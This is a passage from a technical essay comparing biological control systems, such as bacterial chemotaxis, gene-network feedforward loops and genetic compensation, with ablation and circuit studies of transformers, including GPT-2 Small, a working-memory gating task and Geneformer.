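Here $u$ drives the production of both $x$ and $y$, and $x$ removes $y$. In the long run $x$ equals $u$, so $y = u/x = 1$ for every positive value of $u$. Changing any of the rates moves the final level of $y$, but that level still doesn't depend on $u$. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that $x - y$ changes at the rate $x(y - 1)$, so the system accumulates its error. It therefore fits Yi and colleagues' claim that robust adaptation requires integral feedback "in some form", though this isn't obvious from the original equations. The system can't correct every disturbance. If some outside process doubled the rate at which $x$ removes $y$, $y$ would fall to 0.5 and stay there.

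These two designs may be the only simple ones that adapt. In 2009, Wenzhe Ma and colleagues used a computer to search all possible three-enzyme networks for ones that adapt. The robust ones were all built around either negative feedback through a buffering component or a feedforward loop in which one component stays proportional to the signal, as $x$ does here.

When both designs return to 1, we can't distinguish them by measuring only the final output. Sontag (2025), in *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology*, recommends inputs that change over time, such as ramps and regular cycles, because they can distinguish mechanisms that look identical at steady state. In the first example, if $u$ rises at a steady rate $r$, the integral system lags and its output settles at $1 + r/k$, while the output of the subtracting system with $b = 1$ stays at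 1 throughout. Network researchers face the same problem when they compare only an intact and an ablated model, and varying the dose of an ablation, as Ahmad and colleagues did, is a similar remedy.

### Feedforward loops in gene networks

Cells also regulate which genes are active, using proteins that switch genes on or off. In a *feedforward loop*, gene X regulates gene Z both directly and through an intermediate gene Y. Each of the three links can activate or repress, which gives eight types. The loop is coherent if the direct and indirect paths push Z the same way, and incoherent if they oppose each other.

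A feed-forward loop's function depends on both its sign pattern and its timing. Suppose X activates both Y and Z, and Z becomes active only when both X and Y are present. Y takes time to build up, so a brief burst of X ends before Z responds, and the loop filters out short signals. If Y instead represses Z, Z rises at once and falls when enough Y has accumulated, which produces a pulse. According to *An information-theoretic perspective on feed-forward loop abundances in transcriptional networks* (Nandi, Chattopadhyay and Banik, 2026), these are the most common coherent and incoherent types in *E. coli* and yeast, based on data reported by Mangan and others. Nandi and colleagues point out that known functions don't explain how common all eight types are, and that some of the differences in abundance may result from non-adaptive evolution.

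Counts also depend on which networks researchers examine. In *E. coli* and yeast, the pulse-producing type outnumbers the other incoherent types. Kadelka, Butrie and colleagues (2020), in *A meta-analysis of Boolean network models reveals design principles*, counted 3,847 feedforward loops in 132 expert-built models of particular biological processes and found that the pulse-producing type was the rarest of all. They suggest that the earlier samples may have been too small, or that models of one process may differ from maps of a whole genome.

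A feedforward loop can also hold an output nearly steady. *Homeostasis in Gene Regulatory Networks* (Antoneli, Golubitsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of a yeast loop in which all three links repress. When regulation of the first gene varies widely, the protein made by the last gene stays almost constant, but the other two proteins don't. This pattern persists when the rates in the model change. The paper distinguishes this near-constancy from the stricter case of an exactly constant output, as in the chemotaxis equation.

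Judged by the signs of their effects, the name movers and head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small form an incoherent feedforward loop, because the name movers raise the logit of "Mary" directly and lower it through head 10.7. However, head 10.7 does not produce a pulse over time, because each component acts only once at each position in a forward pass. A plot of the logit against depth might look like a pulse, rising after one layer and falling after the next, but those layers have different weights, so the plot would show a sequence of different operations rather than one system responding over time.

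### The two kinds of model side by side

The table below compares the chemotaxis model with typical models of network components. The comparison is this report's analysis of the studies in this and earlier sections, and individual papers do better on some rows than the right-hand column indicates.

| | Chemotaxis | Network components |
|---|---|---|
| Signs | Every link activates or inhibits | Clear for some links, such as those of suppressing heads and the edges of attribution graphs |
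| Strengths | Rate constants that apply in all conditions the model covers | Average effects on selected prompts, and fixed gains for a few units |
| Time | A fast response and a slow correction, with a rate for each | The order of layers, and in a few studies changes from token to token |
| Set point | A formula for the steady activity | None demonstrated in a learned circuit |
| Feedback | Activity controls the removal of methyl groups | None within an ordinary pass, but possible through generated text |
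| Range of conditions | Many attractant levels and thousands of altered versions of the model | Usually one task and a few kinds of prompt |
| Knockouts | Barkai and Leibler proposed testing large collections of mutants | Common, often for every head or layer in turn |
| Doses | Alon and colleagues varied protein levels | Rare, apart from steering strengths and the work of Ahmad and colleagues |

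Some of these gaps are limitations of the models, and others follow from the transformer architecture. With existing tools, researchers could measure strengths over a wider range of prompts or vary a signal in steps. But the architecture rules out feedback within a single ordinary forward pass, so a circuit diagram of that pass should not include a feedback loop.

Some models run the same layers several times in one pass. A layer's output from one round can then return to it as input in the next, so a component could respond to the effects of its own output. Integral feedback would still require a component that accumulates an error and stops changing only when the error is gone. To test for this, one could add a constant disturbance at every round and check whether the output returns to the same value for several sizes of disturbance.

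The same test would work on generated text, with tokens in place of rounds. A researcher would steer the model at several strengths and measure the level at which text quality settles. If quality settled lower under stronger steering, the model would be compensating at most partly, like the leaky system above.

Engineers did build one set point into the transformer, in its normalisation step. If every number in the residual stream becomes five times as large, the normalisation divisor does too, so the result is unchanged. This is feedforward cancellation by division, with the size of the stream in the role of $u$. The set point applies only to overall size, so although normalisation contributes to self-repair, it can't restore the particular information that a missing component provided.

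The network models are probably weakest in practice on the conditions row. Barkai and Leibler claimed that the precision of adaptation stays the same when other things change, and they tested this by changing those things. A comparable claim about the IOI circuit might be that the S-inhibition heads redirect the name movers equally well across names, sentence structures and small changes to the weights. Researchers have tested parts of this, such as different names and a related task in a larger model, but hardly anyone has changed the weights at random and checked which properties of a circuit survive. Such an experiment would be easy to run and could separate what a circuit does reliably from what depends on one trained set of weights.

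### Knockouts and compensation

Biologists encountered the problem of misleading ablations long before network researchers did. *Half dozen of one, six billion of the other* (2015), a critical essay on systems biology, gives an example from the worm *C. elegans*. Early experiments suggested that the gene *elt-2* was the master regulator of gut formation, but worms without it still developed a rough version of a gut. Removing the gene *elt-7* as well caused much more damage, although some well-formed gut cells remained. As with the name movers and their backups, neither gene's importance was clear from removing it alone.

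This could be simple redundancy, in which both genes are normally active and either can perform much of the function. In *genetic compensation*, by contrast, the cell responds to a mutation by changing the activity of other genes. A well-known example is the zebrafish gene *egfl7*, which Andrea Rossi and others studied in 2015. Temporarily blocking the gene's product caused severe blood vessel defects, but most fish with a permanent mutation in the gene looked normal. Some related genes were more active in the mutants but not in the fish with the temporary block, which suggests that those genes compensated for the loss.

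Self-repair in a language model resembles both, but its timing is different. The later components respond within the same pass, using weights that training fixed before the ablation. A closer equivalent of genetic compensation would be to ablate a component, train the model further, and compare the other components with their earlier state. The zebrafish result suggests that the effects could be quite different from those of an ordinary ablation, because the model would have time to build a substitute. This inference from biology would need testing.

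The worm and the zebrafish also show why it helps to measure the remaining parts before and after a knockout. The system was redundant if the substitute was already as active before the knockout, and it compensated if the substitute became more active afterward. Network researchers can make this measurement for every component at once, whereas biologists have to choose which genes to measure and when.

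### Where network researchers have the advantage

Network researchers can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model and measure everything in it, which biologists can seldom do with a cell. Barkai and Leibler also had to assume that CheB acts only on active receptors and work out the consequences, while someone studying an attention head can directly see which quantities it multiplies.

Even the chemotaxis model leaves out the steps between receptor activity and the motor, and treats the number of active receptors as the output. *E. coli* is also an unusually simple case. Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network*, note that most bacteria have several versions of the same proteins, which makes their pathways more complex.

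Models that experts build by hand contain mistakes. Kadelka and colleagues checked the published rules of 132 models and found that 232 of the 15,379 regulators had no effect on the gene they were supposed to regulate. These errors occurred in 26 of the models. One rule with twelve inputs always output "off". Such redundant inputs are easy to find when a model is written as explicit logic, but a prose description of a circuit would hide them. This is a reason for neural network researchers to write circuits as programs that a computer can check.

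*Half dozen of one, six billion of the other* questions whether regulation in animals divides into separate modules at all, because nearly any disturbance changes the activity of many genes, often thousands. It illustrates this with an experiment by Adrian Thompson, who used a process modelled on evolution to configure a programmable chip to distinguish a low tone from a high one. The process succeeded after about 4,100 generations, using an area of only 100 cells. Thompson then held fixed every cell whose output made no difference. Five of the cells that still mattered had no connection to the rest of the circuit, and one of these had a large effect, apparently through physical properties of the chip that designers normally ignore.

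A transformer's computational graph includes every influence that one part has on another, so the transformer can't contain a hidden route of this kind. But researchers can omit a route from their analysis, as they do with entropy neurons when they treat the normalisation scale as constant.

Complete access doesn't guarantee understanding either. In a 2002 essay, Yuri Lazebnik imagined biologists trying to repair a radio by removing its parts one at a time and naming each part after the damage its absence caused. They would find the parts the radio needs, but they couldn't fix a radio in which a part was merely out of tune, because their description had no quantities. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried something similar on a simulation of a real microprocessor running three video games. They could read and control every transistor, and they found some whose removal stopped one game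 but not the others. But a transistor carries out elementary operations that any program may use, so it would be wrong to call these the transistors for that game.

Jonas and Kording had nearly all of network researchers' practical advantages, and single ablations still explained the chip poorly. This is a serious warning for studies that name a head after the task on which it was found. The best protection is probably to test a component outside the original task, as McDougall and colleagues did with head 10.7, and to state its mechanism precisely enough to predict what a partial change will do.

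### Gates in a working-memory task

In models of human working memory, circuits that link the frontal cortex and the striatum act as gates. An input gate controls whether new information enters memory and where it goes, and an output gate controls which stored item affects the next response. Traylor, Merullo and colleagues asked whether a transformer develops similar mechanisms when it learns a task that neuroscientists designed to require such gates (*Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, 2024).

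The task has two memory registers, each holding one symbol. At every step, the model receives an instruction (store or ignore), the name of a register and a symbol. It must output whether the symbol matches the one in that register. If the instruction is "store", the new symbol then replaces the old one. The researchers trained small transformers with two layers of two attention heads each and no MLP blocks. They studied in detail one model that answered every test question correctly. The best simple shortcut they tried was right 80% of the time.

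The first layer gathers the instruction, register and symbol of each step at the position of the symbol. The second layer then uses attention to find the step that last stored something in the relevant register. Keys for "store" steps received 86.8% of its attention, and keys for "ignore" steps received 0.4%. When the researchers used path patching to give a "store" step the keys of an "ignore" step, attention moved away from the patched step in every case. Changing the register in the "store" step had the same effect, but changing it in an earlier step did not. Changing the register in the question altered the query, and attention moved to the other register's contents.

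Traylor and colleagues conclude that the keys act as input gates and the queries as output gates. The interventions support this well as a description of the model's behavior. The resemblance to the brain is weaker for the input gate, because an ignored symbol stays in the transformer's context. Its key fails to match later queries, but a head that computes keys and queries differently can still retrieve the information. In the brain, a closed input gate keeps an item out of a memory with limited space. The researchers acknowledge that transformers don't share this limit and are poor models of how people process sequences.

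The mechanism also closely resembles the lookbacks in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, where one label marks an earlier token and a matching label retrieves it. Attention may simply be good at this, in which case the resemblance to the brain would reflect the task more than either system. Training other architectures on the same task and looking for gates would help to test this explanation. Traylor and colleagues found that transformers that performed better showed stronger signs of gating, which is some evidence that gating helps with the task.

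### A network trained on cells

Neural networks trained on biological data bring the two subjects together and create a new source of confusion. Geneformer is a transformer that treats genes as tokens and learns from measurements of gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, extracted features from it with a sparse autoencoder and ablated each of 4,065 features in one layer. The study recorded 1.39 million effects on features in three later layers, counting only effects that passed a threshold for size and consistency.

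An arrow between two features in this map shows only what the model computes, not how genes regulate each other. Two genes may be active together because one regulates the other or because a third gene controls both, and either pattern helps a model predict gene activity. Kendiukhov cites his own companion study, which found that attention-based methods capture this kind of co-expression rather than causal regulation. An intervention inside the model tests whether the model uses an association, but it would take an experiment on cells to test whether that association is causal in a cell.

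Kendiukhov also ablated features in groups. Removing two related features together had, on average, 74% of the summed effect of removing each alone, and removing three had 59%. Only 0.14% of the effects he examined for groups of three were larger than the sum. He interprets this as widespread redundancy and as evidence that the model has no logical gates that need several features at once, although such gates are common in cells.

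The numbers don't support either conclusion very well, as a simple example shows. Suppose that an output is 1 when its inputs are present:

| How A and B produce the output | Drop after removing A | After removing B | After removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Either one is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When either input is enough, which is redundancy in the ordinary sense, removing both does more damage than the separate removals combined. Gong and colleagues found this with the name movers and their backups. When both inputs are needed, removing the second adds no further damage, so the joint effect is half the sum. Geneformer's joint effects were smaller than the sum, so on this measure they look more like the case where both inputs are needed than like redundancy.

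That doesn't prove that Geneformer contains such gates. Joint effects would also be smaller than the sum if a later feature had already fallen to zero and couldn't fall further. Telling these explanations apart would require adding the features, separately and together, to a cell that lacks them, as well as removing them. If both are needed, neither should have much effect when added alone. Biologists run the equivalent test when they switch on two regulators in a cell that normally has neither, and in Geneformer it would take only a few lines of code.
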